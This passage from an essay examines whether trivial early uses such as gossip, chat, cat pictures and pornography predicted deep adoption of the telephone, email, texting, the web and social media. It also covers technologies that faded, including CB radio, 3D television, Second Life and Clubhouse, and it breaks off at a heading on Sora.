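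| Sweden | 20.7 | 2.05% | 1.3 |
| Finland | 16.6 | 2.52% | 2.0 |
| Switzerland | 13.0 | 2.66% | 2.6 |
| United Kingdom | 12.7 | 2.51% | 2.5 |
| Japan | 10.6 | 2.06% | 2.5 |
| France | 10.6 | 1.93% | 2.3 |

Americans, who paid flat fees, talked the most. Most other countries charged for local calls by use, yet Swedes talked almost twice as much as the French, so the flat fee can't be the only reason for the differences between countries. The last column does not establish that price was another reason, because dividing by more minutes gives a lower cost per minute.

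The comparison is more useful as a warning that minutes per day are a poor guide to how much people would lose without a telephone. Americans talked about three and a half times as much as the French but spent only about one and a half times as large a share of national income on the telephone. Many of the extra American minutes were presumably calls that people enjoyed when they cost nothing extra but would have skipped at French prices. Some may have been modem connections to the early internet, which flat fees also made cheap.

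Long-distance calling also depended on price. Three minutes from New York to San Francisco cost $18.50 in 1917 and $1.35 in 1970. AT&T began to offer cheaper night rates in 1919. Odlyzko suspects that the company wanted to attract private callers without giving business callers the same discount. People who could not afford a social call across the continent in 1917 had little way to show the company that they wanted to make one.

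### The subscribers who left

By Fischer's figures, the share of American households with a telephone fell from about 42 percent in 1929 to about 32 percent in 1940. Most of the loss came in the first years of the Depression, but the decline started earlier on farms. Fischer's *Technology's Retreat* (1987) reports that a million fewer farms had telephones in 1940 than in 1920, and that at least a third of the farm homes that once had a telephone lost it.

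A great many farmers gave up the telephone, even though they had been using it for company and amusement well before the decline began. Maver (1907), in *Widening Applications of the Telephone*, thought that the telephone had changed social life nowhere more than in the farming communities of the American West, where it had virtually removed the sense of isolation and neighbours held musical evenings over the line.

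Lack of money is the obvious reason farm households gave up their telephones. Farm prices collapsed after the First World War, years before the rest of the economy did. Flat fees, which had encouraged so much talk, made the problem worse. A household that paid by the call could save money by chatting less and keep the line for emergencies, but one that paid a fixed fee could save only by cancelling.

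Farm families also had substitutes for the telephone. Calls were overwhelmingly local. John notes that as late as 1941, 98 percent of American calls stayed within a single state, and a farm family's calls went largely to people nearby. A family with a car could visit those people, shop in town and fetch the doctor, and could use a neighbour's telephone when driving was not enough. With these substitutes, many families apparently lost less by cancelling their service than they saved on the bill.

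Each departure could then make others more likely. Farmers often ran their own lines as cooperatives, so the members shared the upkeep. If a line with 12 households cost $120 a year to maintain, each would pay $10 and could reach 11 others. If four households left, the remaining eight would each pay $15 and could reach only seven. Network effects make a service less attractive as it shrinks, and sociable users may feel the loss first because they use the line mainly to talk to friends.

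How much each of these causes contributed is uncertain. Farm families who cancelled gave up a quick way to check prices or call a vet as well as a way to gossip, so the decline doesn't show that gossip mattered less to them than business. It does weaken the assumption that people will keep a technology they enjoy for company when money is short. Telephones reached most American households only after the Second World War, when incomes were much higher.

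### Concerts by wire

Promoters of the telephone suggested light uses other than gossip. Bell thought broadcasting might be one of its main purposes. A University of Minnesota talk (2005), which draws on *America Calling*, lists some of the things promoters proposed sending down the line: news, concerts, church services, weather reports, school lectures and even Christian Science healing. According to the same talk, they found it inconceivable that someone would buy a telephone in order to chat.

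Telefon Hirmondó, in Budapest, was the most durable attempt at broadcasting by telephone. Subscribers picked up a receiver to hear news and entertainment. It started in 1893 and was still running after the First World War. An American imitation, the Telephone Herald of Newark, New Jersey, opened in 1911 and folded soon afterwards. Radio eventually provided the same service without a wire to every house.

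Conversation and concerts by telephone could both seem frivolous, and a forecaster in 1893 who knew only that people used telephones for amusement could not have predicted which would last. The difference was that a telephone line had an advantage over its rivals for conversation but hardly any for concerts. This fits Odlyzko's argument about contact and content, although two broadcasting services are a small sample.

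### What the order of events supports

The telephone has been adopted about as deeply as any technology, as became clear when a fire knocked out a New York exchange in 1975. Heavy trivial use therefore doesn't rule out deep adoption. A critic who took the Seattle figure as proof that the telephone was a passing fad would have been badly wrong, but he would also have had to ignore the doctors, shops and offices that had been paying for the service for thirty years. Their subscriptions were much better evidence of the telephone's prospects than the gossip was.

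The telephone is a weak example of trivial early uses predicting deep adoption, because people first used it for business and errands, as Odlyzko's order of uses would suggest. Gossip became common later, as the general public began using the telephone, and cheaper service can explain both.

It is harder to say whether gossip also helped the telephone spread. AT&T's managers, who had money at stake, came to believe that it sold subscriptions. But they advertised sociable calls during a decade when the share of households with a telephone fell, and the later recovery came as incomes rose. A proper test would compare places with similar incomes and telephone service, some of which discouraged chatting while others did not. The companies in Indiana and Oregon asked regulators to let them discourage it, which might have provided part of this comparison, but the regulators refused.

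## Case history: email and texting

Texting is a better example of light use coming first than email, which fits the pattern less well than people often assume. Both look like better examples than the telephone, because ordinary messages between people became the main use of systems designed for something else. Doctors and shops had been paying for telephones for decades before gossip became common on them.

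### Mail on a network for sharing computers

The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, linked laboratories funded by the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Each laboratory wrote programs for its own kind of computer, and the others usually could not run them. Over a network, a researcher could log in to a distant machine and use the program there. The first four sites went online in 1969.

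Lawrence Roberts, who directed the project, wrote in his plan of October 1967 that a network could carry messages between people, but that this was "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers" (quoted in Shoch 2023, *Internet-history Digest, Vol 45, Issue 38*). In 1986 he listed a message service among the five reasons the plan had given for building the network, which makes him sound keener on messages than he had been. The 1967 remark, often quoted as a blunder, concerned only the reasons for building the network, so Roberts could still have expected people to send messages.

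Users of a single shared computer had been leaving each other messages for most of the 1960s. In 1971 Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the firm that ran the ARPA network, combined two existing programs. One added text to a user's mailbox file on the same machine, and the other copied files between machines, so together they could add text to a mailbox on a distant machine. Tomlinson's program ran on the PDP-10, a popular computer, under an operating system called Tenex. BBN gave Tenex away to other ARPA sites, according to *The Computer as a Communication Device* (2019), and it soon became the most common system on the network. Many sites could therefore try email at almost no extra cost.

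Hardy (1996), in *The Evolution of ARPANET email*, found that researchers avoided the subject of email in official reports and academic papers until about 1976 because they thought it superfluous to the network's scientific purposes. Some of the traffic would have supported that view, such as the mailing lists for wine tasters and science fiction fans. The busiest lists sent so many messages that they sometimes threatened to jam the network, and their members kept them going by persuading administrators that the heavy traffic was an important research problem.

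Most early email had a serious purpose. An early study found that 60 to 80 percent of messages went to people in the same office area, and Hardy concludes that researchers first used email in place of internal memos. The "To", "From", "Subject" and "cc" lines also come from the memo. Those who ignored email did so partly because it posed no interesting technical problem, whereas telephone managers had complained about gossip.

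Managers also did much to spread email. Stephen Lukasik, ARPA's director in the early 1970s, soon had most of his office directors and programme managers using it to write to him, each other and their contractors. Quartz's *Email’s first real user was also the first person to compulsively check* describes how he left meetings about once an hour to connect a briefcase-sized terminal to a telephone and answer his messages. Laboratories that wanted money from ARPA had an obvious reason to use email too.

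J. C. R. Licklider, who had first promoted the idea of the network, and Albert Vezza explained in 1978 why researchers liked email. They could write tersely and type badly, even to a superior, without offending anyone. Unlike a telephone call, a message left a record, did not require both people to be free at once and let the writer skip the small talk. EDP Analyzer (1977), a trade report, describes engineers, researchers and managers using the network's message services many times a day. Frank Heart, who led the team that built the network's equipment, recalled that people "began to depend upon it".

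### How much of the traffic was email

Many histories report that email made up 75 percent of ARPANET traffic by 1973. In a 2020 mailing-list discussion, *Was email really already 75% of ARPANET traffic by 1973?*, the historian Thomas Haigh asked where the number came from. The replies led to Lukasik, who remembered a 1974 study by the research organisation MITRE, but nobody in the discussion could find it. Gizmodo's *In the 1970s Email Was Special* also relies on Lukasik's account. Three network pioneers told Haigh that email probably accounted for most of the bytes by the end of 1973, though perhaps not most of the packets, the small units in which the network sent data.

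Dave Crocker, one of those pioneers and a contributor to the early email standards, gave a different account in another thread, *questions on arpanet*. He had no numbers but recalled reports through the 1970s and 1980s that remote logins dominated the traffic. Both accounts could be right if those reports counted packets, because remote logins produced many nearly empty ones. History of Computer Communications quotes Robert Kahn, one of the network's designers, as saying that email probably led in the number of actions people took, while other activities probably moved more bits. Kahn's account is the most useful here because traffic volume is a poor guide to the traffic's value.

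Odlyzko estimates that email typically made up less than 10 percent of internet traffic around 1990, and that by 2000 the web carried about 20 times as many bytes as email. Yet in surveys at the time, people said they would much rather give up the web than email, and they split about evenly between giving up email and giving up the telephone. These answers are hypothetical, but they come closer to measuring dependence than byte counts do.

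Email had become a basic tool of office work by then, and it remained one. In a 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center, 61 percent of American workers who used the internet called email very important to their jobs, while 24 percent said the same of their mobile phone and 4 percent of social media.

### Spare capacity on a mobile phone

Texting began as a minor part of GSM, the digital standard that European telephone companies designed in the 1980s for mobile calls. The encyclopedia article *Short Message Service* traces it to a proposal discussed in Oslo in February 1985. Friedhelm Hillebrand of Germany and Bernard Ghillebaert of France defined a service that would deliver short written messages to mobile users and confirm their arrival, which an ordinary pager could not do. Messages could have up to 160 characters and travelled in spare capacity on the channels that phones already used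 to communicate with the network. Thurlow and Brown say in *Generation Txt?* that the industry first intended the service purely for commercial purposes.

DW's *Happy Birthday* recounts that Vodafone technicians in Britain tested texting with the message "Merry Christmas". Few people used it for several years afterwards. Then phone companies introduced pay-as-you-go plans, which needed no credit check and let customers buy vouchers in advance. Teenagers could now own a phone without running up a bill for their parents, and many then discovered texting.

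Odlyzko cites figures from the British regulator Oftel that show how quickly this happened. Britons sent 159 million texts in the second quarter of 1999 and 1.42 billion in the same quarter of 2000, almost nine times as many. Growth in the number of subscribers explains only part of the rise. Dividing total call minutes by minutes per subscriber suggests that the number of subscribers nearly doubled, so the average subscriber sent almost five times as many texts, going from roughly one every nine days to one every two days. Over the same year, the average subscriber's calls fell from 4.8 to 4.2 minutes a day, which Odlyzko attributes to newcomers on prepaid plans.

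The industry had high hopes for the Wireless Application Protocol (WAP), which brought simplified web pages to phones, but it disappointed. Odlyzko, who holds that people value contact with each other above professional content, thought the industry should have expected this. But WAP also required a new handset and loaded pages slowly over a connection that often cost money by the minute, while a text cost about 10 pence and worked on phones people already had. Odlyzko also predicted that 3G networks would mainly encourage more voice calls and would not provide internet access. People took up the internet on their phones in huge numbers once speeds, screens and prices improved, so WAP's failure is poor evidence that they did not want content.

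### What the teenagers wrote

Grinter and Eldridge (2001), in *y do tngrs luv 2 txt msg?*, studied ten 15- and 16-year-olds in Cambridgeshire, England. The teenagers logged their texts for about a week in the autumn of 2000 and later discussed them in groups. Plans with friends, such as meeting at the cinema, accounted for 26 percent of the 236 messages they sent, and gossip or chat for 20 percent. Another 15 percent arranged a time to talk on the home telephone. A few were goodnight messages to a boyfriend, girlfriend or close friend, which the sender could write in bed without waking anyone.

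Grinter and Eldridge, in *Wan2tlk?*, found a higher share of chat, 39 percent, when they grouped the same teenagers' sent and received messages into 223 conversations. They counted an opening such as "what's up" as chat even if nobody replied, and they included gossip and help with homework. Depending on the method, chat made up a fifth or two fifths of the same ten people's texting. The sample was also small and came from an affluent area, and the teenagers may have left out messages they did not want an adult to see. Flirting does not appear in the logs, but everyone admitted to it when asked in a discussion group.

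People mocked texting as chatter, but part of its appeal was that it kept chatter short. Several teenagers said they texted to avoid talking. On a phone call they had to ask how the other person was and risked what one girl called a "massive long conversation", whereas in a text they could just ask where someone was. Licklider and Vezza had praised email for the same reason in 1978.

Other researchers found that messages with little information could still carry obligations. Taylor and Harper observed teenagers for *Age-old practices in the 'New World'* (2002) and concluded that their phone use closely resembled ritual gift-giving. In *The Gift of the Gab?* (2003), they used this resemblance to explain why texting was popular with the young. On this view, a goodnight text matters because someone sent it, whatever it says, much as danah boyd later argued about tweets.

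Critics at the time dismissed texting as an unreadable code. Thurlow and Brown quote a British commentator who in 2002 called it "penmanship for illiterates". They examined 544 texts that students at Cardiff University had sent or received and found that abbreviations made up less than a fifth of the content, so the messages were mostly ordinary English.

### Codes, reminders and money

Some of the teenagers' messages resembled those institutions later sent. The teenagers texted each other reminders to bring things to school, and they chose texting because friends checked texts promptly, while email or voicemail might go unchecked. A clinic that texts a patient the day before an appointment relies on the same habit. Grinter and Eldridge expected teenagers to keep texting when they went to work in offices, and mention that people had already used texts to organise protests against Joseph Estrada,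 then president of the Philippines.

Banks also began using texts to verify customers. When a customer logs in or makes a payment, the bank texts a code to the number on file, and the customer types it in to show that they have the phone. Even a person who never chats by text can therefore be locked out of an account if a text fails to arrive. Banks have substitutes, such as codes generated by an app, and texted codes are known to be vulnerable to thieves who persuade the phone company to move a customer's number to a new SIM card. Many banks kept texted codes anyway, since they work on nearly every phone and the customer has nothing to install.

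In 2007 the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a service that let people send money from a simple phone. A customer hands cash to a local agent, who credits the customer's account. The customer then chooses a recipient and an amount from a menu on the phone. Both people receive a text confirming the transfer, and the recipient can collect the cash from another agent. Texts carried the instructions, but the service also needed thousands of agents with cash on hand, which people's earlier chatting by text could not have supplied.

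Personal conversation has meanwhile moved to internet messaging apps in much of the world. In 2025 Meta reported that its app WhatsApp had more than three billion monthly users. The people who chatted most did not depend on texting in particular, and they switched when something cheaper came along. Banks and clinics, which adopted texting later, still send ordinary texts and have found it harder to switch, because a text can reach customers whose choice of app they do not know.

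### Did the chatter build the channel?

Teenagers adopted texting before banks did, which fits the popular story. But GSM phones could receive texts before teenagers took an interest, so their chatter did not create the channel. Cheap prepaid plans also came before the chatter, and they would have led many people to get phones even if nobody had gossiped by text.

Emergency alerts offer a rough comparison with texting. Most people think of them as texts, but the United States and Britain send national alerts by cell broadcast, which delivers one message to every phone near chosen masts without using phone numbers. Cell broadcast belongs to the same GSM family of standards as texting, but it could not support conversation, and it was little used for years. The United States began sending such alerts in 2012, and Britain held its first national test in 2023. Banks and clinics could adopt texting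 easily because millions of people already knew how to read a text and phone companies were earning enough from it to keep the service working well.

This modestly supports the claim that trivial use helped cause serious use. Phone companies could charge for each text, while nobody would pay for a broadcast, and that alone might explain why texting caught on and broadcasts did not. The companies might also have built up texting among business customers, as they first intended, without the teenagers, though probably more slowly. The causal claim is weaker still for email, because the memos that made it indispensable to ARPA's offices did not depend on the science fiction fans.

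## Case history: the web and social media

The web, like the telephone, had serious users before frivolous ones. Tim Berners-Lee proposed it in 1989 at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to help researchers find one another's documents on incompatible computers. CERN let anyone use the software for free from 1993, and the public soon associated the web with fan pages, pornography and pictures of a coffee pot. Researchers in a computer laboratory at Cambridge University had pointed a camera at the pot so that colleagues elsewhere in the building could check for coffee before walking over. Once the picture was on the web, people around the world looked at it for fun.

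Social media are a better test than the web of whether trivial early uses lead to deep adoption, because the web was built to help scientists at a physics laboratory share information. Facebook began in 2004 as a site for Harvard students, and Twitter, which opened in 2006, asked its users "What are you doing?"

### What people did on the early internet

Ethan Zuckerman worked in the 1990s at Tripod, a company that hosted personal web pages. Zuckerman (2008) recalls in *The Cute Cat Theory Talk at ETech* that the staff believed the web existed to give college graduates advice on renting apartments, applying for jobs and investing. But their users wanted to publish their own material, and the company had to work out how to make money from collections of cat pictures.

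Surveys from the time show more practical uses. Times Mirror Center's *Technology in the American Household* (1995) surveyed 4,005 Americans, of whom 3 percent had ever used the web. Among people who went online by any route, 53 percent used email at least once a week, 41 percent did research or communicated for work, 30 percent read news, 23 percent joined discussion groups and 19 percent looked for information about entertainment. The published list does not include pornography, which few people would have admitted to using. But the web's frivolous reputation probably also came partly from the fact that anyone could look at a fan page, while people outside a firm did not see its engineers' email.

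The researchers also asked people how much they would miss each technology if they lost it, which is close to a measure of dependence.

| Technology | Users who would miss it "a lot" |
|---|---|
| Computer | 63% |
| Newspaper | 58% |
| Cable television | 54% |
| CD-ROM drive | 40% |
| Online services and the internet | 32% |

A forecaster who trusted these answers would have backed the CD-ROM over the internet. The answers were probably accurate for 1995, when there was little online to miss, but they could not reflect what other people were about to build. By October 1996, 73 percent of online users told the Pew Research Center, formerly the Times Mirror Center, that they had used the web, up from 21 percent the year before. More of them were going online for pleasure, and more were looking up travel and financial information.

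Among the rival online services, people used America Online and Prodigy more for pleasure and CompuServe more for work. America Online took over CompuServe's service in 1998, but Prodigy had also faded, so use for pleasure alone did not decide which service survived.

For the Pew Research Center's *Getting Serious Online* (2002), Horrigan and Rainie interviewed 1,501 Americans in March 2000 and again a year later. On a typical day in 2001, 19 percent of internet users did research for their jobs, up from 14 percent. The number who emailed relatives for advice rose by 70 percent, and the number who emailed them about worries by 63 percent. Meanwhile, the average session shortened from 90 minutes to 83, and the share of users who went online on a typical day fell from 59 percent to 54. People were using the internet for more purposes but spending less time on it, so someone who looked only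 at the hours would have thought they were losing interest. Rainie wrote that the internet had gone "from novelty to utility" for many Americans.

It is less clear that early trivial use caused the later serious use. Horrigan and Rainie did not compare people who began with games and chat to people who began with work. Employers were also connecting their offices at the time, and the number of Americans who went online from work rose from about 43 million in March 2000 to 55 million in January 2002. That would have increased serious use even without the games and chat.

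### Clifford Stoll's column

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had helped catch a computer hacker, had been online for two decades when Newsweek published his column "The Internet? Bah!" on February 27, 1995. The 1995 Blog's *Classic off-target essay appeared 20 years ago* (2015) calls it something of an online cult classic. Stoll scoffed at a prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. In the extract in Wondermark's *True Stuff*, he dismisses visions of telecommuting, online commerce, virtual communities and more democratic government as "baloney".

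Most of Stoll's reasons for doubting the internet had nothing to do with frivolity. He complained that it was full of unedited data and that nobody could tell what to ignore. According to The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995*, he also found reading a book on a disc an unpleasant chore and said nobody could take a laptop to the beach. Elsewhere that year, he doubted that people would work from home, because workers without meetings would become isolated and less loyal, as quoted in Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll*.

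Much of the column was a fair description of early 1995. Only 8 percent of the online users in the Times Mirror survey had bought anything online in the previous month, and 87 percent of those who read news online said that it had not changed how much they relied on traditional sources. Stoll's mistake was to assume that these conditions would last. Amazon began selling books that July, but they were printed, so his complaint about reading from a disc did not apply. WJC (2018) points out in *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* that Stoll's book *Silicon Snake Oil* also had little to say about the web, in the year that easy browsers and better search engines made it popular.

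Some of Stoll's doubts held up. No CD-ROM replaced teachers, and most office workers kept commuting until the pandemic of 2020. But print newspapers have since lost most of their paying readers. The column also goes by the title "Why the Web Won't Be Nirvana", and *A Generation On* (Elhefnawy, 2022) argues that people might remember Stoll as clearer-eyed than his contemporaries if he had claimed only what that title says.

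In one passage of Gizmodo's *The Internet?*, Stoll does infer the internet's future from its chatter. He compares online discussion to citizens band radio, with its nicknames, harassment and anonymous threats, and concludes that "when most everyone shouts, few listen." The comparison was reasonable, since Americans had taken up citizens band radio as a craze in the 1970s and mostly dropped it. But web pages don't compete for airtime as people on a radio channel do, and search engines could help readers find the few pages they wanted. Stoll is therefore a weak example of a critic misled by frivolity, because he was wrong mainly about how fast the technology would improve.

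### How far pornography drove the technology

Pornography was the most disreputable early use of the web, and some writers give it much of the credit for the web's success. The journalist Samantha Cole writes in *How Sex Changed the Internet and the Internet Changed Sex* that the internet "was built on sex". According to a summary in American Heritage, the historian Jonathan Coopersmith makes the more limited argument that buyers of pornography help to establish a market for a new medium, and that their share of that market shrinks as mainstream customers arrive.

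His best evidence concerns the video recorder. Shops began selling sexually explicit tapes in 1977, a year before Hollywood films came out on tape, and over the next few years explicit tapes made up more than half of recorded tape sales. By the mid-1980s their share was under 25 percent. Between a third and a half of the early traffic on Minitel, France's national network of home terminals, was sexual.

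These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Many people bought a video recorder to tape television programmes and watch them later, so pornography made up a much smaller share of what people did with the machines than its half of prerecorded tapes suggests. A large early share also does not show how many people would not have bought a recorder without pornography. If Hollywood's films came only a year later, pornography may have led some people to buy a year earlier and changed little in the long run.

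The money that trivial uses bring in is a more convincing link between them and later adoption. By 1996 an estimated 1.5 percent of international telephone calls were pornographic. Companies routed many of them through small countries such as Niue, in the South Pacific, whose telephone company charged a high toll and split the proceeds. Frederick Lane, a lawyer who wrote a book on the industry, argues that this income helped such countries build telephone networks that could attract other businesses. But most of the calls went on to operators in cities such as Toronto, so it is uncertain how much the islanders gained. On the web, pornographers were among the early online retailers and developed some of the systems for verifying payments, though banks and shops also had strong reasons to develop such systems.

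Even if pornography sometimes speeds up a technology's adoption, its presence is nearly useless for predicting adoption, because it appears on technologies that succeed and on those that fail. American Heritage observes that every new information technology since the printing press has been used for pornography. Zuckerman treats it as a test of whether a medium works at all, like tapping a microphone to hear if it is on.

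Search records show the retreat that Coopersmith describes, at least as a share of all searches. Amanda Spink and Bernard Jansen studied what people typed into search engines, and University of Pittsburgh's *Percentage of Sex-Related Web Searches Is Down by About Half Since 1997* reports that the share of searches about sex had fallen by almost 50 percent, while the share about business and commerce had risen by 86 percent. Commerce grew alongside the earlier use without replacing it, and a falling share does not mean that people lost interest. If the total number of searches doubles while the share about sex halves, the number of searches about sex stays the same.

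### Two thousand tweets

Pear Analytics, a market research firm in San Antonio, Texas, studied Twitter in 2009 to settle an office argument. According to the firm's own account in Stephen's Lighthouse's *Study*, some staff thought people used Twitter for news, while others thought it was all self-promotion that few people read. *40% of tweets are “pointless babble* (Digital Strategy Consulting, 2009) reports that Pear captured tweets every 30 minutes from 11:00 to 17:00 on weekdays for two weeks, collecting 2,000 in total, and sorted each into one of six categories. *Most Twitter Feeds Just Nonsense, Report Says* (Eddy, 2009) adds that the tweets were in English and from the United States.

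| Category | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointless babble | 811 | 40.55% |
| Conversational | 751 | 37.55% |
| Worth passing along | 174 | 8.7% |
| Self-promotion | 117 | 5.85% |
| Spam | 75 | 3.75% |
| News | 72 | 3.6% |

*40 percent of Twitter messages 'pointless babble'* (2009), a news report on the study, gives "I am eating a sandwich now" as its example of babble. Crikey's *Twitter "40% pointless babble" what twaddle* (2009) objected that the categories were subjective and poorly defined, and that reporting results to two decimal places hid basic flaws. The sample was too small to justify two decimal places. With 2,000 tweets, chance alone can move a share of 40 percent by about two points either way, and babble's lead of 60 tweets over conversation could be due to chance. The sample also left out evenings and weekends, when people might chat more, and private messages, which probably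 contain even more chat.

A more basic problem is that Pear counted each tweet equally. If people posted ten million tweets in a day, 360,000 would be news at Pear's rate, and a single earthquake report could reach millions of readers while a tweet about a sandwich reached only a few. The percentage of messages that look important is therefore a poor measure of how important the service is.

In the reply that Vator carried, danah boyd, then a researcher at Microsoft and a fellow at Harvard, gives two purposes for this phatic talk. One is "social grooming", the small attentions by which people maintain their ties. The other is awareness of what friends are doing and feeling when they are apart.

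She wanted people to value sociability for its own sake, and complained that too many technology enthusiasts and marketers were obsessed with Twitter as the next news outlet. Her defence was not a forecast that Twitter would become a serious source of information. Others did make forecasts. In May 2009, after reading Fischer's history of the telephone, Rourke argued in *Why Social Media Is Like The Telephone Circa 1915* that social media would become a utility that people used without thinking about it.

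Critics were also inconsistent about Twitter. Crawford (2010), in *What's Happening*, notes that people called it both "pointless" and "addictive". Those who called it addictive had already noticed that people kept coming back to it.

### Cute cats and censors

Zuckerman thinks that cat pictures make social media more useful for politics. His "cute cat theory" begins with the observation that most people who become activists use the services they already have instead of looking for special activist software. Those services were built for sharing holiday videos and pictures of pets.

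A government that blocks a popular website to silence dissidents also cuts off its other users. In Tunisia, an activist known as Astrubal made a video using photographs from plane-spotting websites to show that the presidential jet had made many trips to Europe, although the president rarely left the country. The government had blocked his blog for years, so he also posted the video on DailyMotion, a popular French video site, and the government blocked all of DailyMotion. Tunisians who had no interest in the president's jet could no longer watch cat videos there, and they found out that their government censored the internet. Some would learn to get around the block with proxy servers, which pass web traffic through another computer, and would then have a skill that dissidents need.

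Governments often block whole sites because precise censorship is difficult. Filtering by keyword requires inspecting all the traffic on a network, which is expensive for an entire country. Blocking one page's address is simple, but the publisher can easily move the page. In Bahrain, citizens used Google Maps to show how much of their crowded country was palace grounds. The government blocked the whole service, then gave up when bloggers protested.

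Zuckerman (2013) maintains in *Cute Cats to the Rescue* that tools for sharing cat pictures are often more effective for activism than tools designed for activists. He had already conceded in 2008 that the cat-picture tools had faults. Twitter was easy to block, and one campaigner described how hard it was to move a community of 400,000 users from Facebook to Avaaz, a campaigning site where they could raise money more easily.

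The theory also has a large exception, which Zuckerman himself described. China blocked many foreign sites but let Chinese companies offer video, photo and blog services, and made those companies do the censoring. People could still share cat pictures, so they had little reason to notice what was missing.

More recent cases fit both the theory that trivial use protects serious use and its exception, which is that the protection fails where people can easily take their trivial use elsewhere. In September 2025, Nepal blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. Young people who were already angry about corruption filled the streets, police killed 19 protesters in one day, and the government lifted the ban that night. The prime minister resigned the next day. Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022 and faced no comparable revolt, partly because Russians could keep chatting on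 domestic services.

Cat pictures make the tool politically harder to remove, even if they don't help activists write better pamphlets or bring in new activists. This route differs from those that involve revenue or network effects. It supports the causal claim in countries that censor, though it concerns whether a technology survives more than how deeply people adopt it.

### News, offices and shops

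News made up 3.6 percent of the tweets Pear sampled in 2009. In the August 2026 survey of 5,166 American adults behind Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet*, 59 percent said they got news from social media at least sometimes, up from 53 percent the year before. Pear's figure is a share of tweets rather than of people, so the two aren't directly comparable, and a person can get news from a feed that is mostly babble.

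"At least sometimes" is also a low bar. PRSA's *Breaking News Paths* (2026) reports that when Pew asked American adults in 2025 where they turned first for breaking news, 36 percent named a news organisation they preferred, 28 percent a search engine and 19 percent social media. This suggests that most people who see news on social media have somewhere else to get it.

Governments and businesses also adopted these services. Chinese diplomats post on X (formerly Twitter), although China blocks it at home. In 2023, the EU's statistics office, Eurostat, found that about three in five EU firms with at least ten employees used social media. Dependence is harder to measure, but New York's transit authority evidently liked Twitter and could manage without it. In April 2023, when Twitter wanted to charge for automated posts, the authority stopped posting train alerts there and directed riders to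 its own website and apps. It returned about a week later, after Twitter restored free access for public services.

Small firms that find customers through a social media feed may have fewer alternatives. In December 2024, TikTok told a US court that a one-month shutdown would cost small businesses more than $1 billion in revenue. TikTok was fighting a ban, so it had an incentive to give a high estimate, and some customers would have found the same shops on Instagram.

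### Relying on something and regretting it

Rourke's comparison with the telephone does not extend to legal age limits. Businessmen once told their wives to stay off the line, but no country set a minimum age for having a telephone. On December 10, 2025, Australia began requiring social media companies, including the owners of Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, X and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Courts can fine a company up to A$49.5 million. Denmark and Malaysia announced plans for their own age limits that year.

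Australia exempted messaging apps, so a 14-year-old may still write to friends but may not have an account on a service with an endless video feed. The exemption roughly follows Odlyzko's distinction between contact and content. It also suggests that lawmakers did not object to chatter. They worried about how much time children spent on the feeds and what they saw there, a complaint that makes sense only about a heavily used technology.

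Many young users share the worry. In a Harris Poll of Americans aged 18 to 27, published in 2024, 47 percent wished TikTok had never been invented and 50 percent said the same of X. Only 15 percent said so of YouTube, so respondents distinguished between platforms. Sixty percent said they spent at least four hours a day on social media. In a Pew survey published in 2025, nearly half of American teenagers said social media mostly harmed people their age, but only 14 percent said it mostly harmed them personally.

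Network effects can explain why someone would use a service every day and still wish it didn't exist. For example, a student's friends might arrange everything on one app. On an invented scale, a world without the app scores 0 for that student.

| Situation | How well off the student is |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the app | 0 |
| Everybody has it, including the student | −10 |
| Everybody has it except the student | −40 |

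The student loses 30 points by leaving alone but gains 10 if everybody leaves together, so the student stays, as does everyone else in the same position. Researchers who pay students to give up social media have found preferences of this kind.

How much a person depends on a technology can therefore differ according to whether they alone lose it or everyone does. The student would be worse off losing only their own account but better off if the whole service closed. The usual measures, such as hours of use or the money a person would want for quitting, capture only the loss from quitting while others stay. By those measures, TikTok could look as deeply adopted as the telephone, even among people who would vote to abolish TikTok.

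## Case histories: technologies that stayed toys or faded

The telephone, texting and the web all succeeded. Several other products also attracted large numbers of users and confident forecasts while people used them mainly for fun, but they later shrank or closed.

### Popular for a while

Citizens band (CB) radio lets people talk over a few miles without a telephone line. Americans could use it from 1958, and for years it mostly served small businesses and hobbyists. During the oil shortage of 1973 and 1974, truck drivers used it to find diesel and to warn each other about speed traps. Other motorists then started using it and adopted nicknames and trucker slang. In January 1977, the Federal Communications Commission received close to a million licence applications. Within a few years most of the new users had stopped, and in 1983 the commission stopped requiring licences.

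The chatter itself contributed to CB radio's decline. Everyone within range shared the same channels, 23 until 1977 and 40 afterwards, and only one person at a time could speak on each, however many people had sets. A set therefore became more useful as the first neighbours bought their own, then less useful as the channels filled up. A telephone company could build more lines to carry more gossip, but CB users could not add channels. Truckers had a practical reason to put up with the noise, and many kept their radios.

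Television makers began selling 3D sets in 2010, a few months after the film *Avatar* filled cinemas. The research firm DisplaySearch counted about 2 million sets shipped that year and more than 41 million in 2012. But many buyers got 3D as an extra on a good television, so shipments were a poor measure of demand for it. The BBC estimated that about half of the 1.5 million British households with a 3D set watched the opening ceremony of the 2012 Olympics in 3D, but only about 5 percent watched the Queen's message in 3D that Christmas. The BBC suspended its 3D programmes in 2013, and the last big manufacturers left the 3D market in 2017.

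Second Life, a virtual world that the American company Linden Lab opened in 2003, is still running. Its users walk around as animated figures, make houses and clothes, sell them to each other, dance, flirt and have simulated sex. In 2007 Sweden opened an embassy there, and the research firm Gartner forecast that 80 percent of active internet users would have a "second life" in some virtual world by the end of 2011. A year later Gartner estimated that nine in ten corporate projects in virtual worlds failed within 18 months. In 2013 Linden Lab reported 36 million accounts but only about a million monthly visitors. Some of those visitors spent many hours a week there, but this intense use never spread beyond a small group.

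Clubhouse, an app for live group voice chats, rose and fell much faster. It opened in April 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, and admitted new users by invitation. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated 9.6 million downloads in February 2021, 2.7 million in March and 0.9 million in April. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion that month. Twitter and others had already copied the format, and people went back to seeing their friends. In 2023 Clubhouse laid off more than half its staff.

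### Sora

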